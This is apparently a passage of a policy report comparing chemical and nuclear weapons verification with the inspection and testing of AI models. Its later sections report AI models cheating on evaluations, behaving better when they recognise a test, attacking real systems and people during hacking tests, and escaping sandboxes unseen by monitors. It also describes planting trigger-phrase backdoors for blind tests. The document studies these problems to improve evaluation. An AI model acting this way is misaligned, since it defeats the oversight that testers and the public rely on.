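Syria joined the Convention within weeks of the Ghouta attack, under heavy international pressure. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by mid-2014 an international mission had removed all of them from a country at war. Much of the most dangerous material went to an American ship, which neutralised it at sea. The removal probably prevented many deaths, since neither Assad's forces nor the Islamic State could then use those chemicals.

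But the declaration was incomplete, and the attacks continued. Syrian forces increasingly used chlorine, a common industrial chemical that isn't on any schedule but is still illegal to use as a weapon. Sarin was also used at Ltamenah in March 2017 and at Khan Sheikhoun a few days later.

The OPCW's fact-finding mission could say whether an attack had involved chemical weapons, but not who was behind it. A joint UN-OPCW team identified those responsible until late 2017, when Russia blocked its renewal in the Security Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation itself identify the attackers in Syria. Its new team reported in 2020 that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks at Ltamenah. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* calls this the first time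 that the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

Assad's government denied all such attacks, and Russia disputed both the evidence and the OPCW's right to assign blame. Russia also complained that the investigators of the Khan Sheikhoun attack had visited neither the town nor Shayrat, the air base from which the United States said the aircraft had flown. The complaint about the town has some force, because investigators who haven't collected their own samples must rely on other people's account of where the samples came from. However, The Century Foundation reported that the OPCW had formally asked for help in reaching the town safely, and that it considered the air base irrelevant at that stage because the investigators weren't allowed to identify the attacker.

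The fiercest dispute was over an attack in Douma on 7 April 2018. It killed about 43 people and injured more than 500, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020). Inspectors reached the town two weeks later. Russia and Syria said that rebels had staged the attack. Two former OPCW inspectors also challenged the official report, and one argued that the gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air. The OPCW replied that neither had seen all the later evidence. In 2023 its investigators examined and rejected the staging theory, concluding that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine.

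The findings had limited consequences. al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020) explains that the Convention has no real means of enforcement because it assumes that countries willing to join will comply. In April 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation. Russia could veto any stronger measure in the Security Council.

Inspectors progressed much faster after Assad fell, as with Syria's hidden reactor fuel. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that his government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

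### Russia

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the world's largest stockpile, and finished destroying it under OPCW observation in September 2017. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. Russia hadn't declared any Novichoks, and the schedules didn't yet list them.

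Britain invited OPCW experts to take their own samples. The designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison and found it very pure. Russia denied involvement and complained that Britain had refused to investigate jointly.

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a different chemical weapon that incapacitates people. The OPCW replied that its own staff had put a chemical used to make BZ in the control sample to check the laboratory's work. Detecting it was therefore the correct result. At the same meeting, on 18 April 2018, the Director-General defended the "credibility and integrity" of the whole network, as TASS's *OPCW director general emphasizes credibility, integrity of designated laboratories* (2018) reported. Controls make results more reliable, but this one also gave Russia a true detail that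 it could present misleadingly.

OPCW members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019. The next year the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia. An OPCW team took samples from him in Berlin, and designated laboratories found a nerve agent of the same family in them. That agent still wasn't on the schedule. Russia again denied responsibility and said that Germany had refused to share its evidence.

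British prosecutors have charged three men over the Salisbury attack, and police say all three are Russian military intelligence officers. A public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack, a conclusion Russia rejects. The OPCW has made no finding on who was responsible, because Britain asked it only to identify the poison.

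## Whether nuclear and chemical inspection methods work on AI models

IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium, and OPCW laboratories can find traces of sarin in soil. A trained AI model, however, is a set of files that a company can copy onto a few disks. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" say this leaves inspectors with nothing to count. Supporters reply that inspectors can count AI chips.

The supporters are mostly right about computing, where a form of nuclear accounting could work. But a benchmark measures how a model behaves, which counting chips can't reveal. For testing models, the OPCW's methods for protecting secrets and checking laboratories are more useful than the IAEA's accounting.

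### The dispute over what inspectors can count

A month after OpenAI's leaders called for an agency, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that checks like the IAEA's wouldn't work on AI, because it is mostly software and has many ordinary uses. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, require special materials such as plutonium, which inspectors can detect from tiny traces. Afina and Lewis preferred other models, including an expanded ITU.

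Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), think chips are a poor substitute for plutonium as a target for controls. Smugglers have reportedly brought large numbers of advanced chips into China despite American export controls. Chinese companies may learn to make equally good chips, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer of them.

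Supporters point out that a large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks in buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA's combination of inspections, cameras, samples and satellite images a "vital role model" for monitoring such sites. In the literature that Hatz reviewed, the main reply to the sceptics is Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control. Baker argues that AI agreements could be about as easy to verify as nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the necessary technology in advance.

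The supporters are more convincing about the largest training runs, but inspectors who can see a data centre may still not know what it is doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that inspectors can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation by electricity use alone. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when the users weren't trying to hide it. Start-ups have also trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. These models are small by current standards, and it isn't clear whether the method can keep up with frontier models.

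The sceptics have a stronger case about what happens after training. A company can make any number of copies of a trained model, which a thief cannot do with stolen plutonium. Daley (2026) therefore concludes in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors have to detect a forbidden training run while it is still going on. If they find out after the company has copied the model, it is too late to prevent anything.

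### Accounting for 90 days of computing

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The chips run for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40% of their full speed. They perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is about three times the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The company says it used the chips to train one model, and inspectors can confirm all but 1% of the total. The remaining 3.1 × 10²³ operations could cover several things:

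- *Training a small model.* The unexplained computing is only about a thirtieth of the EU threshold, so a secret frontier model wouldn't fit. It is about half of what it took to train BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. A company could train a model of that size by hiding the same amount in two successive 90-day periods.
- *Retraining the declared model.* Ansari notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. The company could therefore remove the model's refusals or improve its hacking skills.
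- *Using a model.* A model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations to process each token. The remainder would be enough for about 2.2 trillion tokens, which would allow an enormous number of attempts at breaking into computer systems.

With an error of 1%, inspectors could therefore rule out a secret frontier training run at that site, but not a dangerous version of the declared model.

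Even 1% is optimistic. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write that chips may run at anything from below 1% to around 90% of their full speed, and that inspectors have no simple way to measure this from outside. One method is to count the hours that the chips were active, then work out how many of those hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (operations per hour at full speed × assumed utilisation).

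In the example, the chips were active for 21.6 million chip-hours. If the inspectors correctly assume 40% utilisation, the declared training run accounts for all of those hours. But if they think a competent company should reach 50%, the run accounts for only 17.3 million, and an honest company has to explain the other 4.3 million. If the inspectors accept 40% and the company secretly reached 50%, it could have done another 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train BLOOM 13 times.

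Nuclear inspectors at large plutonium plants have to choose how strict a limit to set, because a limit loose enough to avoid accusing an honest operator may also let a theft go undetected. AI inspectors would face the same choice, but they would also have to keep tightening their limit. The computing needed for a dangerous model falls as training methods improve, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb doesn't shrink much from year to year.

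Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips' pattern of power use with the pattern expected for the declared work, and helping inefficient companies run their chips faster. They also recommend methods that need no new technology, such as interviews and whistleblower protection. Any of the hundreds of employees on a large AI project might know about a violation, though a government could choose loyal staff and tell each of them very little.

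Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of waiting for cheat-proof hardware. They wrote a week after more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the companies want proof that a slowdown is happening, with the same rules for everyone at the same time. Human auditors could ask why 4.3 million chip-hours were missing, which electricity readings alone can't explain, but they would also see many of the company's most valuable secrets.

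Governments, not engineers, would have to decide how much unexplained computing is acceptable. Daley recalls that in 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a nuclear test ban, while the Soviet Union offered three. Each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept rather than on seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

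### Which IAEA tools carry over

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's verification tools separately, whereas most of the dispute treats the agency as a single model to copy or reject. She looks for an AI counterpart to each tool and assesses how hard it would be to build, which institutions and governments would have to agree, and how long it would take. She describes three of the tools in detail.

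The most feasible inspection method to adapt for AI is a database of public information. The IAEA's version collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries they follow. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI, covering new models, patents and chip shipments, without anyone's permission.

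Krawec gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting, in which governments tell the IAEA more than their agreements require. AI companies already do something similar when they publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. They could also report misuse and give details of outside audits, but they would be free to stop reporting at any time.

Krawec gives a low rating to the physical inventory, the itemised list of nuclear material that a plant submits. An AI company could list its chips and servers without any new technology, but no international body has both the power to demand the list and the duty to keep it confidential. Her three ratings therefore depend more on whose permission each tool needs than on engineering.

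Many of the IAEA's other tools measure nuclear material, and these don't transfer directly to AI. Inspectors can wipe surfaces to collect nuclear particles, but a language model leaves none. The closest equivalent would be a tamper-resistant counter of operations inside each chip, which doesn't yet exist in a form that inspectors could trust. Ansari, who rates 20 hardware methods, cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such counters and another four years to install enough of them. Inspectors could already visit data centres and monitor their electricity use.

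Krawec's strongest general lesson from the IAEA is that inspectors should compare information from several independent sources. This would help them catch a company that declared fewer chips than it has. But none of the three tools she describes in detail involves questioning a model, so none could replace a benchmark.

### Who inspects whom in arms control

Inspectors also need an employer. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a study for a research sprint linked to Uppsala University, examined 99 verification arrangements in 31 arms control agreements. It found that the number of parties to an agreement best predicted who did the inspecting.

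| Who inspects | Agreements between two parties | Agreements between more than two |
|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 95% | 53% |
| A body that the treaty created | 5% for both kinds of body together | 26% |
| An existing outside body | | 21% |

This isn't very surprising, since two governments have little reason to set up an organisation for work their own officials can do. The 99 arrangements also provide fewer than 99 independent cases, because many come from the same treaties.

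International bodies ran only 21% of all the arrangements but nine of the 13 that allowed challenge inspections. Governments seem to prefer an outside inspector when one of them is accusing another. But the figures don't measure how well the arrangements worked, and no OPCW member is known to have requested a challenge inspection.

Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with direct government oversight of AI laboratories while preparing for an international inspectorate in the long run. This advice is sensible, and NIST's AI centre already follows the first half through its testing agreements with developers. However, the data support the advice only to a limited extent, because under arms control agreements governments mostly check on each other rather than on companies.

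### Proving which model the inspectors tested

Even if perfect accounting showed inspectors that the company had trained exactly one model, they would still need a benchmark to find out whether the model could help somebody make a nerve agent.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the comparison with nuclear inspection fails for AI models. Tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. People who test a model's abilities also have to be as capable as the model, a requirement that nuclear inspectors don't face.

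The argument that inspectors cannot prove absence is correct, but it applies to nuclear inspectors too, as Iraq showed. The argument that inspectors cannot test for abilities they lack themselves is too strong, because a computer can check whether a model's cyberattack worked even if none of the inspectors could have written it. The argument is more convincing for chemistry, where an expert has to judge whether a new method would work and may not be able to.

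Inspectors also have to know that the model they test is the one customers use. A company could submit a cautious version and sell a more dangerous one. The two might also differ by accident, because companies often update their models.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes several ways to check that the model customers use is the one that was tested. The most exact uses a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single number in the model changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the model from it. Secure chips could calculate the model's hash during the test and again when customers use it, then sign both results so that inspectors can compare them. Developers could also keep tamper-evident records of each change to a model.

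A matching hash proves that the files are the same, but a company can still change the product by changing the model's instructions, filters or tools. The hash would have to cover these as well. Even a harmless correction would produce a new hash, so governments would need a rule about which changes require a new test.

Inspectors could also rerun a sample of customers' queries on the declared model and compare the answers with the originals. The same model may answer the same question differently each time, partly because developers add randomness and partly because chips round numbers in different ways. Baker and colleagues think developers can remove these differences by recording the random choices, keeping queries in the same batches and using whole-number arithmetic. The answers should then match exactly. Storing the queries would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model,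 but many customers wouldn't want anyone to keep them.

The simplest check is to repeat the test through the public service, which requires no special hardware. But the developer may see the questions, so inspectors would want new ones. If a model scores about 60% on two different sets of 75 questions, the difference between its scores has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the scores could differ by up to 16 points by chance. This check would therefore catch a crude substitution but could easily miss a subtle one.

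### A sealed test for secret models and secret questions

The developer doesn't want inspectors to copy its model, and the inspectors don't want the developer to see their questions. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build, inspect and guard together. A chemistry benchmark might run there as follows:

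1. Secure hardware in the company's own data centre records a hash of the model that serves customers.
2. Both sides read the program that will run the test and agree on what it may release.
3. The company sends in the model and the inspectors send in their questions, both encrypted.
4. The program checks the model against the hash, asks the questions and grades the answers.
5. The program releases the score with a digital signature, and neither side sees the other's files.

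Some of this technology exists. Several chip designers offer "confidential computing", which lets a program work on encrypted data without revealing the data to the machine's owner. Baker and colleagues report that UK AISI has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests, but they expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. Ansari explains that designers built these features for cloud computing and generally didn't try to stop sophisticated physical attacks on the chips.

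The arrangement also makes it harder to do the test well. The developer is safest if the program releases only a pass or fail, because longer output could carry stolen information. But evaluators need the transcripts to notice that a model ran out of space or that the test environment was broken, as the joint exercises of the International Network showed. A sealed test could therefore produce an authentic but wrong score.

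Harack and colleagues estimate which kinds of AI agreement governments could verify now, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Today | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
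| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies in data centres | No | Maybe |
| Regulating AI computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

An international rule requiring companies to pass a safety test before releasing a model would count as regulating data centres. The estimate of five years is in some ways cautious, because Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train models across many sites and with much less computing power. They think governments could develop and install monitoring devices for network cables within months, but new security features inside chips would take years.

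However, these are expert judgements about systems that nobody has built at full scale, and they depend on governments starting the work. The "yes" also applies more to the means of checking compliance with a rule than to the quality of the test. Harack and colleagues still consider the possibility that a model may deliberately underperform an open problem.

### What the OPCW's methods could add

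Managed access, the OPCW's practice of negotiating what inspectors may see, could reduce the problem with sealed tests. Inspectors could choose 50 transcripts at random and read them in a secure room while company staff watched. They could take notes on faults in the test but could not copy the transcripts. The company could cover details that revealed how it had built the model, provided it showed by other means that those details did not affect the result.

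Random selection would also help inspectors check which model a company was using. Suppose the company runs an undeclared model on 5% of its servers. If inspectors pick 60 servers at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of picking at least one that runs the undeclared model. But a company can replace a model much faster than a government can clean up a chemical plant, so the servers would have to record their hashes before the inspectors announced their choice.

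Secrets can still leak slowly under managed access. Daley warns that even a series of narrow reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and job advertisements. He wants the inspected side to be able to check exactly what the inspectors collected and kept. He also doubts that anyone has yet shown this can work against a determined government.

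The OPCW's blind tests of laboratories would be easier to adapt, because an organiser can plant a particular behaviour in an open-weight model. The organiser might train one copy to explain a harmless invented procedure only when the user includes a certain phrase, and leave another copy unchanged. Each laboratory would receive both copies without labels and have to say, with evidence, which one had the hidden behaviour. Like the OPCW's blank sample, the unchanged copy would show whether a laboratory raised false alarms.

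The organiser could use similar tests to check the benchmarks themselves. Harack and colleagues recommend "meta-evaluations", which examine whether a secret test measures what its owner says it does. A developer would have good reason to ask for one before letting a foreign government run hidden questions on its model, because the questions could be designed to extract trade secrets.

Blind tests could show that a laboratory follows its procedures, rarely raises false alarms and finds the kinds of behaviour that organisers know how to plant. A dangerous ability that emerges in ordinary training may be much harder to find, because nobody knows in advance what to look for.

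## Whether a safety test can stay valid long enough to become a standard

Standards committees usually standardize a method after laboratories have used it for years and know its faults. In AI, some have moved much earlier. The ITU has approved standards for benchmarks, and SC 42 is drafting one. The people who run safety tests for governments are more cautious. When NIST released its draft guide to benchmarks in January 2026, it wrote that consistent practices for AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". UK AISI thinks AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute proposes working out best practice with developers first, then using it to inform formal standards.

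There are four main reasons for this caution: test questions leak, models cheat, models recognise tests, and models outgrow them.

### Leaked questions

A benchmark with its answers online may end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve half the problems of a certain kind, and 30% of the test items have leaked into its training data. If it has memorized those answers, it scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%. A rival with the same ability, whose developer removed the benchmark from its training data, scores 50%.

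In a test of dangerous knowledge, leaked questions make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is at least the safer mistake. In a test of refusals, they can make it look safer than it is, because a developer can train the model to refuse the leaked questions and it may still answer similar ones.

A model with internet access can also find answers during the test. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a CAISI post from late 2025, collects examples. Scale AI had caught models searching for benchmark answers, and their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks are real bugs that programmers have since fixed, agents searched the project's history for information about later versions of the code.

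### Models that cheat

Software usually checks whether an agent has completed a task. An agent that can write and run code may find a way to pass the check without doing the work. METR saw models change the tests or the scoring program. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made some common benchmarks impossible to solve, so models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

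CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intention, even if the model broke no written rule. CAISI is judging the measurement rather than the model, because a model that uses a loophole may score higher than one that does the task properly.

UK AISI found in July 2026 that every model it checked had tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models searching the internet for solutions, attacking computers outside the exercise and probing the testing software for answers. In one task that a set-up error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. Unlike the Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers, the institute saw no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks a model's training matters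 more.

Asking the model about cheating afterwards is not a reliable check. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. UK AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand and uses another AI model to look for suspicious actions. It believes no undetected cheating has affected its published results, but it can't be certain.

A reviewer who reads only a few transcripts can miss cheating. If a model cheats in 1% of its runs, a reviewer who reads 50 random transcripts has a 39% chance of seeing a case, and would have to read about 300 for a 95% chance. CAISI recommends using AI tools to read more transcripts, and encourages evaluators to share how they did the review. Evaluators may not have time for this before a release, and a review can't always make a result usable. UK AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's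 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the 96% figure means

Evaluation awareness undermines tests of behaviour more than tests of ability, because a model that recognises a test of honesty can act honestly during the test and not elsewhere. To pass a chemistry test, a model still has to know the chemistry, even if it recognises the test, though it could deliberately do badly.

UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a check on whether it behaves as its developers intend. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Taylor and colleagues track how easily a monitor could catch a misbehaving agent. They conclude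 that this is getting harder, in some respects faster than they expected.

UK AISI's earlier alignment paper, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, tested four Claude models on 297 scenarios. In each one, the model plays a research agent inside an AI company and works through a whole task alone. AI graders and human reviewers searched the transcripts and found no spontaneous sabotage by any of the models. If each scenario counts as one independent run, zero cases in 297 would normally put the true rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But that limit applies to real work only if the models behave the same way there, and all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

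A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and can believe it and still act normally, so the 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 misbehaves whenever it thinks nobody is testing it. Nor does the figure show how well the model separates tests from real work, which also depends on how often it suspects a test in ordinary use. Suppose half of its runs are tests. If it also suspects a test in 90% of ordinary runs, its suspicions are right only 52% of the time, but if that rate is 10%, they are right 91% of the time.

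Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seems to have shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. It also points out that these scores don't show whether the choices were better or worse, or by how much.

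In a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This large drop suggests that a test can make the model look much better behaved than it is. The experiment used only one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. A model that guesses it is being tested may also react differently from one that is told.

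A clean result from a model that suspects it is being tested is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a bad result is of danger. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had attacked real people during a UK AISI hacking test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thought the situation was a simulation.

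Evaluators may soon find it harder to measure a model's suspicion that it is being tested. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can, without writing down any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do that much reasoning without writing it down could probably also work out that it is in a test without writing that down.

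### Tests that become too easy

A benchmark is "saturated" when the best models get nearly everything right. In May 2026, about a month after the first version of Mythos Preview came out, a newer version became the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished the previously unsolved exercise, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. That isn't saturation, but it leaves less room to measure further improvement than a standards committee would want.

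Near the top of the scale, even large differences in ability produce small differences in score. Suppose one model fails six of 200 items and another fails two. The first fails three times as often, but the scores are 97% and 99%. The standard error of that two-point gap is about 1.4 percentage points, so chance could easily explain it.

A saturated test of dangerous abilities is still useful to a government because it shows that the model can do every task in it, but it can't show how much more the model can do. Evaluators then have to build a harder test, and any pass mark tied to the old one loses its meaning.

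### Why 200 items may not be enough

Even a fresh, secret and cheat-proof test has a margin of error, and evaluators often calculate it without saying what they are trying to estimate. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced NIST AI 800-3 in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions.

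Suppose a benchmark has 200 dangerous requests and a model gives usable help with ten of them, a failure rate of 5%. If the 200 requests are a random sample of all similar requests, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 8%. If the law allows a failure rate of at most 3%, nobody can tell from this test whether the model meets that limit.

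But suppose the model fails the same ten requests every time and never fails the other 190. Its failure rate on this benchmark is then exactly 5%, with no margin of error, which is above the 3% limit. These results lead to a ban if the law refers to the failure rate on these 200 requests, but they are inconclusive if it refers to the rate across all similar requests. The wider rate usually matters more for safety, because attackers won't keep to the 200 requests.

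The number of items needed depends on how close the model is to the limit. These are rough figures for an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, which side of a 3% limit a model is on:

| True failure rate | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 70 |
| 5% | 670 |
| 4% | 2,500 |
| 2% | 2,000 |
| 1% | 440 |

A test the size of DualChem, which has 600 questions, would be unreliable for models that score close to the limit. A regulator could set the limit further from where most models score, or state in advance how it will treat inconclusive results.

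Repeating the same items sometimes makes the estimated failure rate more precise. If the model fails every request at random 5% of the time, running each of the 200 requests ten times gives 2,000 independent results, and the interval narrows to about 4–6%. If it always fails the same ten requests, more runs add no information about requests outside the list. NIST gives a real example from two sets of reasoning tasks on which models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on each question about simple tables than on each question about logical fallacies, but their results varied more from one table question to another than from one fallacy question to another.

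NIST's preferred method, a generalized linear mixed model, estimates both kinds of variation. It treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, so it can also estimate performance on questions outside the test. CAISI used a similar method to rank DeepSeek V4 Pro. When CAISI tried the mixed model on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, it found that the model could give correct estimates with narrower intervals than existing methods. It requires more assumptions, which evaluators can partly check.

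NIST wants evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. A standard could reasonably require that now, since the requirement doesn't depend on which AI models exist. But statistics can't fix a badly chosen sample. If the chemists who wrote the requests all overlooked the same route to a nerve agent, the interval will be wrong no matter how carefully evaluators calculate it.

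### Four versions in seven months

Anthropic produced four versions of its strongest model line between April and November 2026, an average of 72 days apart. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, and it announced the next version in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) on 9 June. The 5.1 versions followed on 1 September and the 5.2 versions on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The ITU took about nine months to move F.748.44 from registration to approval, which was quick for a standard but nearly four times the average gap between versions.

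The delay matters because new models can respond to tests differently, not just perform a little better. In peralice's experiment, telling Fable 5.1 about the benchmark barely reduced its cheating, from 57% to 53%. A committee meeting in September could have concluded from this that a warning in the prompt made no difference. Two months later, with Fable 5.2, it made a large difference. Only four days before testing that model, peralice had published a post on how models often keep cheating when they are obviously in a test.

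### Fixed procedures with changing questions

Supporters of early standards can reply that a committee can standardize how evaluators write, run and report a test, and let them replace the questions as often as necessary. NIST has tested search engines and face recognition this way for decades.

Replacing the questions is a good answer to leakage, but the new ones may be harder or easier than the old, a problem school examiners face each year. An AI testing body could measure the difference by keeping one open-weight model as a reference and running it on both sets. Suppose the reference model scores 40% on the old questions and 30% on the new ones. Its odds of success fall from 0.67 to 0.43, a factor of about 1.56. If a new model scores 45% on the new questions, its odds are 0.82. Multiplying by 1.56 gives 1.27, equivalent to about 56% on the old set. This works only if the new questions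 reduce both models' odds by the same factor, and if the reference model hadn't already seen the old ones.

The work of writing new questions is a bigger obstacle. If a developer released a new model in a series every 72 days, and a body wrote 670 new chemistry questions for each one, it would need about 3,400 questions a year, more than five times as many as DualChem has. The body could reuse questions that never left its own computers, but testing a closed model often means sending the questions to the developer's computers.

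Fixed procedures also help with cheating. A standard can require evaluators to review transcripts, state how many they read and say whether agents had internet access. The review tools will have to change as models find new ways to cheat, but the reporting requirements can stay the same. Saturation is harder, because new questions of the same kind will also be too easy. The standard would need a rule for retiring a test, and governments would have to base their limits on something outside the test, such as whether a novice with the model can complete a dangerous procedure.

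The reply is weakest on evaluation awareness, because models can recognise a test by its general style even when the questions are new. Evaluators could run each scenario with and without a statement that it is a test, as peralice did, and report the difference. This would identify some models that behave better when they know they are being tested. A model that shows no difference could still be unsafe, since it may suspect a test both times.

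A standard for testing hacking skills is therefore realistic now, as long as it specifies the procedures and allows the tasks to change. For tests of honesty or sabotage, a committee could standardise how testers report results, but no one can yet measure enough to certify that a model behaves well.

### Keeping the models inside the test

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, and other organisations had similar failures that year. Any body that tests for dangerous abilities therefore needs a secure facility as well as a good method.

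Anthropic's models got into real outside systems in four cases, all during hacking tests built by the same evaluation partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The search missed the fourth, from January, which the company found in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Few national testing institutes could search on that scale after an accident, so it would be easier to check the connections beforehand.

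Containment is also getting harder. UK AISI asked models to break out of simulated "sandboxes", closed environments that limit what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64% of runs. When it did try to escape the least protected sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so stronger barriers still help.

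UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of them. It tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them, and by 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 during the pause.

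## Who controls access, funding and publication

When a safety test's questions are secret, readers can't check them and have to trust whoever ran the test. That trust is more justified if the testers have enough money to do the work properly, can examine a model against its developer's wishes, and can publish results that embarrass a company or a government. Critics doubt that any existing body is independent and strong enough for this. Events in Washington during 2026 have strengthened their case, though the press has sometimes made CAISI's position sound worse than it is.

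### CAISSI's money and its directors

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story also says that the centre has stopped publishing its research.

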